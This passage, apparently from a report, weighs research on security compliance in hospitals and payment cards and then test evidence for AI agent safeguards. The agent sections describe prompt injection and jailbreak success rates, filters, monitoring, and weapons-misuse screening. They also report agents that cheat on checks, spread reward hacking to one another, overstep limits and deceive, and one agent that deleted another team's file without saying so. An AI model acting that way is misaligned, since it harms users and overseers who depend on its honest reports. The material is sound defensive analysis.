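The typical executive therefore wanted to reduce risk but chose how to do it from something like a list. Several companies had built their own frameworks from their assets, weaknesses and likely attacks, which is an informal way of estimating expected loss. Others applied a standard framework to every part of the business. One security chief admitted that his team often skipped the top ten risks in its framework's ranking and worked on the eleventh, which they thought mattered most. He had begun to wonder why they put so much effort into the framework.

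Executives who did have numbers sometimes changed their priorities because of them. A retailer's security chief knew that exposing his company's card records could bring a $2 million fine. But the company held tens of thousands of card records, compared with hundreds of thousands of records with other personal information, so he treated the loss of personal information as a top threat.

Several executives told Moore and colleagues that citing compliance was the most reliable way to get a project funded, although they then needed another argument for important work that no rule required. Relying on compliance may be a sign of weak support from senior managers. Of the four executives who said they lacked that support, three also said compliance was their main argument for a bigger budget.

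Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory because each conversation went differently. IBM sponsored the research and found most of the participants, so the sample may not represent other companies, especially small ones. Executives may also have made their own motives sound better than they were. Nearly half thought their organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought the same of their peers.

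More recent interviews suggest that compliance still strongly influences security budgets. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former security chiefs in the United States in the summer of 2023. All named at least one compliance standard that affected their daily work, and the median was four. One, from a regulated industry, said senior leaders funded compliance and contractual promises first, and that managing the organisation's own risks depended on additional money. Half of the 16 thought compliance made security easier or closely matched it, and half also thought it slowed security down or wasn't enough.

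Two examples show that a requirement can have little to do with any danger. One company held no card numbers but had a payment-card security certificate because it helped customers with their own audits. Another had people analyse logs by hand because a government contract prohibited automated analysis. Both companies may have made sensible business decisions, but the certificate can't have prevented card theft from a company that held no card numbers.

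Spending labelled "compliance" can also improve security. Some of the security chiefs told Ruth and colleagues that they led with a compliance requirement when seeking money for a project they already favoured, because nobody could question the requirement. If the online shop's engineer wanted least privilege and got it by pointing to a clause in ISO/IEC 42001, the shop would record a compliance cost but get the same protection as if it had funded the work for security reasons. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of spending from spending that only pleases an auditor through interviews alone. They also need to know which organisations later had breaches.

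### Hospitals that invested before a breach

American hospitals are useful here because they must disclose many breaches, and an industry database records which security products they have. In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared spending before a security failure with spending in response to one. They studied 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's summary of the work in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

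An organisation can reasonably wait to see what attackers do before responding, because it then wastes nothing on threats that never appear. Johnson replies that an organisation that looks for weaknesses in advance also learns where it is likely to fail.

Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how the rate of failures over time varies with an organisation's characteristics. Proactive investment was associated with lower failure rates and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. The benefit was larger at the state level, which Kwon and Johnson take as evidence that one hospital's security also protects others.

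In an appendix, Kwon and Johnson (2014) repeat the analysis using estimated costs instead of a count of products. Without legal pressure, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower, while reactive spending made no detectable difference. With legal pressure, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a rate only about 1% lower. But the law itself was associated with a 79% lower failure rate at a hospital that spent nothing.

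The table below shows what those estimates imply for four illustrative levels of proactive spending, assuming no reactive spending. A hospital with neither spending nor legal pressure has a failure rate of 100.

| Proactive spending (units) | Failure rate without legal pressure | Failure rate with legal pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 21 | 79% lower |
| 10 | 66 | 19 | 71% lower |
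| 20 | 44 | 18 | 60% lower |
| 40 | 19 | 15 | 24% lower |

Kwon and Johnson conclude that proactive investments have more impact when organisations make them voluntarily. The figures support this when impact is measured per unit of spending. But hospitals under legal pressure had fewer failures at every spending level in the table, with the widest gap where spending was lowest, so the figures are not evidence that the law did harm. The law may have pushed careless hospitals into improvements that the cost estimates leave out, such as training staff or locking up paper records.

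Differences between the hospitals could distort these results. An investment counts as reactive if it follows a failure at the hospital, so the reactive group consists of hospitals that have already proved vulnerable. They might fail more often than others even if they spent their money equally well. Kwon and Johnson include a statistical correction for this selection, but the correction is only as good as its assumptions about who invests early. A hospital that buys protection without being told to is also probably more careful in general, so its firewall may look more effective because its staff read the alerts.

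The spending figures are rough too. Kwon and Johnson multiplied typical prices for six types of product by the size of the organisation. Intrusion detection, at about $355 per user for three years, therefore counts almost 15 times as much as encryption, at $24. A product counts in full even if nobody ever switched it on.

### Compliance and breaches as separate outcomes

A law may improve compliance without improving security, so it helps to measure both. Kwon and Johnson (2013) measured both at 243 hospitals in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*. They jointly estimated two equations, one in which compliance can affect breaches and one in which breaches can affect compliance, to separate the two effects.

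The effect of compliance depended on how mature a hospital's security operations were. Compliance significantly improved security in immature hospitals but had no effect on actual security in mature ones. Breaches lowered compliance only in mature hospitals. This is the best evidence that compliance can help the weakest organisations, and it fits the pattern in the table above. Mature hospitals may already have done most of what the rules require, so following them more closely changes little.

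In Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* (2014), Johnson says that organisations with a regularly updated security plan get far more from their investments, and he recommends that regulators encourage such plans instead of checklists. Kroll, which helped to run the survey behind this research, sells risk assessments and benefits from that advice. The advice is still sensible, because a plan can direct money to whatever a particular hospital lacks.

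The main weakness is that compliance was measured by what managers believed about their own hospitals. For example, in an earlier paper, Kwon and Johnson's *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (2011), managers at 250 healthcare organisations rated their compliance with three sets of rules from one to seven and reported their breaches. A manager who has just dealt with a breach may give a lower rating than one whose hospital is equally lax but has avoided one by luck. A hospital that looks hard for breaches will also find more of them and seem less secure than one that doesn't look.

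Across all 250 organisations, compliance ratings had no significant relationship with breaches. Audit policies, such as regular reviews and a process for reporting breaches, were associated with higher compliance ratings but not with fewer breaches. Fewer breaches were associated with prevention policies, such as confirming patients' identities, which were not associated with higher ratings.

If that result is right, a hospital could raise its compliance score by spending more on auditing without reducing its breaches. But the paper was a work in progress, and the result changed when Kwon and Johnson added a term for having both kinds of policy. Prevention policies without audit policies were then associated with more breaches, and only the interaction term pointed towards fewer. Prevention may work better when somebody checks that staff follow the rules, which would make audit policies more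 useful than they first appeared.

### Symbolic adoption

Two hospitals can get very different protection from the same security product, depending on how they adopt it. Symbolic adoption means installing or documenting a safeguard without making it part of daily work, while substantive adoption means people use it as part of their jobs. The online shop's adoption of human approval would be symbolic if its clerk clicked "approve" on every refund request without reading it.

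The US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to safeguard patients' data but lets them choose any reasonable technology that meets the requirements. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, therefore asked whether the effect of a hospital's security spending depends on how it adopts technology. They assembled data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, and measured spending by counting how many security technologies each hospital had, from antivirus software to iris scanners.

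Databases don't record whether a hospital's adoption is symbolic, so Angst and colleagues inferred it. Their growth mixture model assumes that hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own path of breaches over time, and uses a hospital's breach history to estimate the probability that it belongs to each group. Older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in the group they labelled symbolic, as were members of smaller hospital chains and hospitals slower to adopt new technology. Their theory had predicted all of this. It had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be more likely to be in the symbolic group, but they were less likely to be.

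In the symbolic group, more security technology was associated with a chance of a breach that rose over the years. The substantive group showed no statistically significant change over time. By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach for hospitals with average spending was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Angst and colleagues had expected security technology to reduce breaches overall but found no such effect. Even for substantive adopters, the benefit they describe is that the chance of a breach stopped rising.

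The 38-percentage-point gap associated with symbolic adoption is large, but it can apply to only a few hospitals. Of the 5,882 hospitals in the 2013 data, 121 had a breach that year. If the model's predictions roughly match that total, the symbolic group can contain at most about 320 hospitals, or 5% of the sample, so the gap doesn't show that most hospitals' adoption was symbolic.

Angst and colleagues also used breaches to sort the hospitals into groups, so the difference in breaches between the groups is partly a result of the sorting. The independent evidence for their theory is that each group mostly contains the kinds of hospital it predicts. But old, small hospitals differ from large, modern ones in more than how sincerely they adopt technology. They may have older computers, too few staff or no money for training, and none of these shows that a hospital adopted technology just to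 impress a regulator.

Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain, because most of them shared an index of patients. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, compared with the 234 that Kwon and Johnson counted from the same sources. A single incident at a large chain could therefore put many hospitals on the same path at once. This might help explain why for-profit hospitals had more than 80 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, after adjusting for the other characteristics. That difference is implausibly large if management attitudes are the only cause.

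The link between more technology and more breaches may arise because hospitals with more to steal buy more protection, which can also make simple comparisons of companies misleading. Better tools may also detect breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about security products might also provoke hackers. To test whether breaches were causing later purchases, they shifted the years in their data, and the results barely changed. That makes this last explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the others.

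Their broader point has some support outside hospitals. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, based on eight years of data from 260 US-listed companies, concludes that investing in security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and that companies must also be aware of threats and how to counter them.

### Gaps in the standards

Symbolic adoption is a failure by the organisation, but the standard itself can also be at fault. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked in *Compliance Cautions* what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard to the letter. Six researchers read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax information, the payment card industry's Data Security Standard, and a standard for the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard, and the team kept an issue only if everyone who had reviewed it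 agreed.

They found 148 issues. Some requirements were so vague that an organisation could comply in an unsafe way, while others left out necessary steps, could not be enforced as written or would directly expose sensitive data. Poorly defined time limits were a common problem. For example, if a rule required the online shop to review its agent's permissions "periodically", the shop could wait five years and still comply.

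Four compliance experts then examined 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from experience, judged ten plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, even though bodies such as NIST say they never intended this. The experts' agreement is more convincing because their jobs depend on the standards. However, Stevens and colleagues prioritized the most serious issues when choosing which to show them, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the other 99.

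These results concern possible weaknesses, not breaches. Stevens and colleagues did not compare organisations that followed the standards with those that didn't, and a standard with 50 flaws could still prevent many attacks. Their work does show that real risks remain even when an organisation gets full marks in an audit. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a huge breach of card data two months later.

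Compliance can also encourage unhelpful behaviour. Stevens and colleagues describe organisations that tidy up before an audit and then neglect security until the next one. One organisation they worked with had assigned a tenth of its staff solely to compliance. If those staff only prepare evidence for auditors, they aren't available to fix security problems.

Some organisations add their own measures where they think a mandate falls short, and *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied them. Standards can also improve. The 2020 audit led to one change in the card standard, even though the researchers found no proper process for reporting a flaw in any of the three standards. Software companies usually have a way to receive reports of security bugs, and standards bodies could easily set up something similar.

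### Certificates for insecure websites

A good standard achieves little if the people who check compliance miss violations. Most online merchants fill in a questionnaire about their card security and pay a company to scan their website from outside, but never have an on-site audit. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well those scans work.

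Researchers built an online shop with 35 deliberate weaknesses, 29 of which a scanner should be able to test for remotely. They bought scans from six services, priced from about $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the site while it still had major weaknesses, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some certified it even after detecting a database open to the internet, which the official guidelines treat as an automatic failure.

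Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool. They found at least one violation of the card standard on 94% of the sites, and violations that should have made the merchant lose its compliant status on 86%.

Part of the explanation may be commercial. A merchant chooses and pays the scanning company and wants a certificate, so a strict scanner might lose customers to a lenient one. But part of the problem is technical. None of the approved scanning services detected SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose scanners, but most of the weaknesses that the card scanners had missed still went undetected. Scanning companies also have to avoid aggressive tests, which might crash a site that is serving customers.

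The figures count violations rather than breaches, and they don't show how insecure the same sites would have been without the card standard. Almost any business that takes cards has to comply, so there is no obvious comparison group. The test does show that a certificate can be very weak evidence that a required safeguard exists. Comparing certified and uncertified merchants could therefore make a useful safeguard look useless, because the two groups may have nearly the same security.

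### Which mandates help

The evidence fits together better if a mandate's effect is split into parts. Suppose that all organisations initially have the same breach rate. The fall in breaches that a mandate brings is then roughly

a × b × c

where a is the share of organisations that lacked the safeguard before the mandate, b is the share of those that go on to use it properly, and c is the share of breaches that it prevents when they do. The values in the table are invented.

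| Mandate | Lacked it (a) | Use it properly (b) | Breaches it prevents (c) | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick security updates, weak organisations | 80% | 60% | 40% | 19% |
| Quick security updates, well-run organisations | 10% | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Governance committee, weak organisations | 80% | 60% | 5% | 2% |

Requiring updates does little for well-run organisations because most had already installed them, which is probably why Kwon and Johnson found no effect of compliance on security in mature hospitals. Symbolic adoption and lenient scanners reduce the share of organisations that use a safeguard properly. The flaws that Stevens and colleagues found make a safeguard less effective even when an organisation follows the text exactly. Because new adoption, proper use and effectiveness multiply, a mandate that does badly on any one of them will achieve very little.

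The calculation leaves out whatever the organisation stops doing to pay for compliance. In theory, those cuts can make a stricter standard counterproductive, but these studies don't measure how often that happens.

By this reasoning, a mandate is most likely to reduce breaches when it requires a few proven measures that many organisations lack, and when an inspector can check that those measures work. Evidence from the Israeli security directive is somewhat encouraging, since companies that fully implemented it dealt with fewer attacks.

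The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme is close to this kind of mandate. It certifies organisations for five basic technical measures: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and malware protection. The list seems well chosen, since secure settings and prompt updates both did well in Woods and Seymour's review. The list also omits committees and most paperwork.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would probably overstate the scheme's benefits, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Some British government contracts require the certificate, so researchers could run a better test by comparing suppliers that had to get it with similar suppliers whose contracts didn't require it, and following both groups for several years. They should also check whether the certified companies installed updates, since a pass on paper would raise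 the same doubts as a pass from a card scanner.

### From hospitals and card payments to AI agents

The finding about immature organisations is probably the most useful one for AI agents. Most businesses are still at an early stage in governing their agents, so if compliance helps organisations that have done little so far, it might help most of them. This is a serious argument for basing a first budget on frameworks, especially for an online shop with no security specialist.

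However, the hospital rules dealt with problems that security engineers had understood for years. The difficulty was getting hospitals to use familiar safeguards such as firewalls and passwords. Engineers are still learning which safeguards work for agents, and a mandate can't pass on knowledge that its authors don't have. It is therefore most likely to help the shop by requiring older safeguards, such as restricting access and keeping backups.

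Most frameworks for agents are also voluntary, or will apply only to some uses. Kwon and Johnson found the lower failure rate under legal pressure, so the shop can infer little from it about how well voluntary guidance works. A large customer that demands a certificate could create similar pressure, but might care only about receiving the document.

Agents also cause some kinds of harm that the hospital studies don't cover, because those studies count only security failures and breaches of patients' data. If the shop's agent cancelled several hundred genuine orders by mistake, no customer records would leak, and the shop probably wouldn't have to disclose the mistake publicly. Researchers couldn't easily repeat the hospital studies for accidents like this, because nobody would have a list of them.

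The results on card scanners may apply more directly to AI agents, because SQL injection resembles prompt injection. In both, a computer treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The approved scanners failed to detect SQL injection, which is older and better understood, so a certifier that examines an agent briefly from outside could easily miss prompt injection. The comparison isn't exact, because an auditor of an agent may have access to its design and logs, which the card scanners did not have.

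Researchers could use the same method to test companies that certify agents. They could build a refund agent with known faults, such as access to every customer's record, a $200 limit that the software doesn't enforce, and an approval screen that lets actions through when nobody responds. They could then pay several certifiers to assess it, and they could publish which faults each one missed. The test would cost much less than a study of real breaches, and it would give buyers a reason to trust the stricter certifiers.

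For now, the shop would do well to start with a short list of technical measures that several good frameworks share, and to check for itself that each one works. Once those are in place, the hospital evidence gives little reason to expect closer compliance to prevent much more harm. The shop should spend any further money on the problem its own estimates rank first, even if no auditor will check it.

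## How much do agent safeguards reduce harm in tests?

In one of the best recent results, added protections cut successful attacks on one company's browser agent from nearly a third of attempts to one in 200. That result covers only one kind of attack, prompt injection. There are far fewer published figures for least privilege and human approval, and nobody has run a comparable test of a governance committee or of system documentation.

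### How a test works

Testers give an agent ordinary tasks and add an attack or a temptation. For the online shop's refund agent, an attack might be an email with a hidden instruction to forward other customers' addresses, and a temptation might be a button that marks a complaint as resolved when it isn't. The testers run the same tasks with and without a safeguard and record how often the attack achieves its goal (the attack success rate) and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

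They need both figures because an agent that ignored all its email would never obey a malicious one. Here are invented results for two filters:

| | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 90% |
| Mild filter | 5% | 88% |
| Strict filter | 2% | 60% |

The strict filter stops more attacks than the mild one, but it leaves the shop's staff with 28 more emails to handle out of every hundred.

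The way testers count also changes the result. They can report the share of attack attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which VentureBeat calls the harder measure. Some developers report the share of attacks that fail. OpenAI's score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol means that about 2.9% got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources on agents, cites research in which seemingly small design choices made a test under- or overestimate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

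An agent that resists every attack in 129 scenarios may still be vulnerable in others. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss them all 5% of the time.

### Training models to resist prompt injection

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the emails, web pages and files that the models read while working. A buyer can't turn this safeguard off to test the same model without it. The nearest substitute is to compare successive models on the same attacks.

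Anthropic publishes such comparisons in its system cards, which report test results for each Claude release. VentureBeat reported figures from the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without added protections, attacks on agents that operate a web browser succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale.

Opus 5 followed in July. No attack on it succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Training may not fully explain this result, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its results include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise.

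Comparing attack success rates from different tests can be misleading. Willison (2025) reported that in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases against Anthropic's first browser extension before the company added protections. That is lower than the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, a much newer model, probably because the attacks improved. A shop that compared the two rates directly could therefore pick the weaker model.

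The source of the malicious text matters too. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material. The lower score is the relevant one for a refund agent, because it reads strangers' emails. A small shop is more likely to run a budget model than the most capable one, and budget models are also improving. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 resists such commands much better than its predecessor.

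Training a model to resist hijacking does not visibly reduce how many tasks it completes. Anthropic found Opus 5 harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 and substantially stronger across its tests of ability. But the company changed many things between the two models, so the resistance training might have reduced some ability while other improvements more than made up for the loss.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

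An attacker who fails once can try again with different text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.6 as an agent using a graphical interface, with windows and buttons.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
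| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Gray Swan found that attackers got past Opus 4.5 within ten tries 33.6% of the time and within 100 tries 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are probably lower because the agent resists almost every attempt on some tasks and is quickly fooled on others. The shop can therefore find the few tasks on which its agent is easiest to fool and give those to a person.

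Newer models resist prompt injection better. In another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, lists results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

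In a 2025 public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, nearly 2,000 people tried for a month to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025). The success rate was low, but with so many attempts, every model broke its own rules at least once, as The Decoder reported.

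### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that reads incoming text or the agent's next action and blocks whatever looks malicious. Tests of Anthropic's browser agent compare results with and without a whole package of added safeguards, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from a filter. On Opus 4.8, the package cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%, a 98% reduction. With the package on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attempts succeeded in any of the 129 environments.

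On Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of 27%. The two reductions come from different models, interfaces and numbers of attempts, and the safeguards may have improved in the months between the tests. But a buyer who saw only one result would judge a filter's effectiveness very differently depending on which one it was.

Several defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks have done far worse once attackers could adapt, so the kind of attacker in a test is as important as the score. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers known attacks on one part of the product. When Anthropic launched a newer version of its browser extension, it used an automated attacker that combined many effective techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. A filter could pass OpenAI's test by recognising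 old attacks, but it would need to handle new combinations to pass Anthropic's.

Another kind of filter checks each tool call just before it happens. Koch and Wellbrock cite a study in which such a check cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed while under attack. A safeguard can improve both because a hijacked agent often abandons its real task. The same review mentions a checker that caught 90.1% of violations on its developers' own benchmark.

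Tests full of attacks can hide the harm done by false alarms. Suppose the shop receives 50,000 emails a year, of which 20 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious emails and wrongly blocks 1% of the genuine ones. The filter would block 19 malicious emails and about 500 from customers. Roughly 96% of its alarms would be false, and a clerk who has released many harmless emails may start releasing them without reading them.

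### Separating untrusted text and limiting access

A design that keeps untrusted text away from tool calls can block an attack without recognising it. If the form passed between the shop's two models has no field for an email address, no incoming message can make the agent send data to an email address, however many times the attacker rewrites it. If the engineers made no mistakes, this guarantee is stronger than a low attack success rate in a test, because it comes from the structure of the software.

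The guarantee is also narrow, because an attacker can still lie about the order number or the complaint and get a refund for somebody else's parcel. Another drawback is that some requests don't fit the form, such as when a customer wants to return one item, exchange another and change the delivery address for a third. If one email in eight is like that, the shop must either send those emails to staff or add more fields, and each free-text field is another way for outsiders' text to enter the system.

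Results for such designs shouldn't be ranked with results for filters and trained resistance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that defences intervene at different layers and that their results are not directly comparable.

*AI agent governance* (2026), by WorkOS, which sells software for managing access, compares two of Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment with no safeguards on, an adaptive attacker failed in all 200 attempts, while on the graphical interface the attacker's success rate reached 78.6%. WorkOS attributes the difference to the actions available to the agent. That may be largely right, but the two settings also differ in what the agent reads and how it reads it, so the comparison can't show how much restricting an agent's actions alone would reduce successful attacks.

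A fair test of least privilege also needs to measure how much damage each successful attack does. Suppose that ten of 100 attacks on the shop's agent succeed and that each exposes 40,000 customer records. If the shop then limits the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in, ten attacks might still succeed, but each would expose only one record. The attack success rate would stay at 10%, so a test that reported only that rate would not show that the safeguard had eliminated almost all the damage.

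Few tests measure these protections. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a study that grades how well developers have built an agent, lists 103 benchmarks found by searching research on agent evaluation. A keyword search linked only eight of these to authorisation, 11 to consequential actions and three to the security of an agent's memory. Keyword matching is a rough method, but the counts suggest that researchers have measured how often agents fall for attacks much more than how well access limits contain those attacks.

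### Human approval

A test of human approval would need reviewers to work through a normal day's requests with a few harmful ones mixed in. Testers would count how many harmful requests the reviewers caught and how many genuine ones they refused. None of the system cards or competitions above measures this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that people get tired of approving and tend to trust automated suggestions, so a study of an alert reviewer handling ten requests would be poor evidence of how the shop's clerk would do on a Friday afternoon.

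A person can only stop the harmful actions they are shown, and there is some evidence that models miss many of these. In one benchmark that Koch and Wellbrock cite, leading models without dedicated safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. If the shop's software recognised 60% and the clerk stopped 70% of those, approval would prevent only 42% of the harmful actions. Today's models are probably better at recognising risk, but the shop can avoid relying on them by using fixed rules, such as sending the clerk every refund above $200 and every message with an attachment. An attacker who learned the refund limit could stay below it, so the limit should be an amount the shop can afford to lose many times.

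The time spent on approvals depends mostly on how often the agent stops to ask for one. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing 20 actions a day takes 40 minutes and reviewing 300 takes ten hours. The larger workload would require an extra employee, who would have a strong incentive to approve actions without reading them.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can work only if the record contains signs of trouble, and so far it usually does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. However, METR could list only incidents that somebody had noticed, which creates a selection effect.

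When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no goal of its own. Even at that rate, a company processing 10 million outputs could have up to 1,000 such attempts to examine.

Monitors miss some cases, and testers can only partly measure how many. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. It checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand, but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. In its own review of past tests, NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases its tool missed.

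The speed of the response matters too. If the shop's agent wrongly cancels ten orders a minute and somebody takes half an hour to react, 300 customers lose their orders. An automatic stop after five minutes would limit that to 50, even though both systems detect the same mistake.

When agents work together, even quick detection may come too late. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check on their tasks. When they learned that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round without having seen another agent cheat. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

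Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's work. Most agents copied a cheat even when its label read "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A monitor that flags a bad action but leaves it in the shared record may therefore let the behaviour spread. If the shop runs several agents, it should remove flagged work from what the others can read.

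### Screening for misuse

Developers screen for misuse with programs that check what a user asks and either refuse or pass the request to a less capable model. Tests usually report how often a determined user gets past. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it launched in December 2026, includes attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. These are the rates at which a single attempt succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

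| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The figures describe finished products and don't separate the effect of screening from that of the model's own training. A safeguard that blocks one method of evasion also may not block others. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after one technique led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Users who want to evade the filter will look for another technique. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attacks still succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

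Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Fable with strict screening and Mythos with looser screening, which makes this safeguard's reduction in completed tasks unusually clear. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the earlier Fable 5's screening was tuned conservatively. It triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and sent flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms, but acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the filters still block some harmless work.

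According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model that the safeguards switch to. A safeguard against dangerous users can therefore move work to a model that is easier to break, and a company that tested the two models separately would miss this problem.

Training a model to refuse involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the test but refused malicious requests least often. Koch and Wellbrock also cite research finding that models that refuse a request in text don't reliably refuse to carry it out with tools.

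None of these tests provides much evidence about the shop's warehouse worker. His request for a former partner's address looks like ordinary work, and a filter built to detect weapons research would let it through. The shop would do better with an access control that checks whether his job involves that order.

### How much the choice of model matters

Agents also cause harm when nobody attacks or misuses them. Gray Swan's tracker covers one form of this, cheating, in which an agent takes a shortcut to make a task look finished or breaks a limit to finish it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report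 the deletion.

Gray Swan had results for 20 models in early December 2026. The table shows five of them, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, a gap about as large as the effect of Anthropic's safeguards on attacks against Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the developer alone is a poor guide to a model's rate, because Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. With five repeats of a scenario set this size, a single run can change a model's rate by up to 0.8 percentage points, so a difference as small as the one between Astra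 and Sol isn't a good reason to choose Astra.

Choosing a better model isn't one of the shop's eight safeguards, but it may prevent more harm than several of them and can also save money. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work and is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). If the shop already uses Opus 5, switching would probably reduce its costs and its risk of a mass cancellation. It should still test the new model on its own refund tasks first, because Gray Swan's scenarios differ from the shop's work and Anthropic has an interest in selling the newer model.

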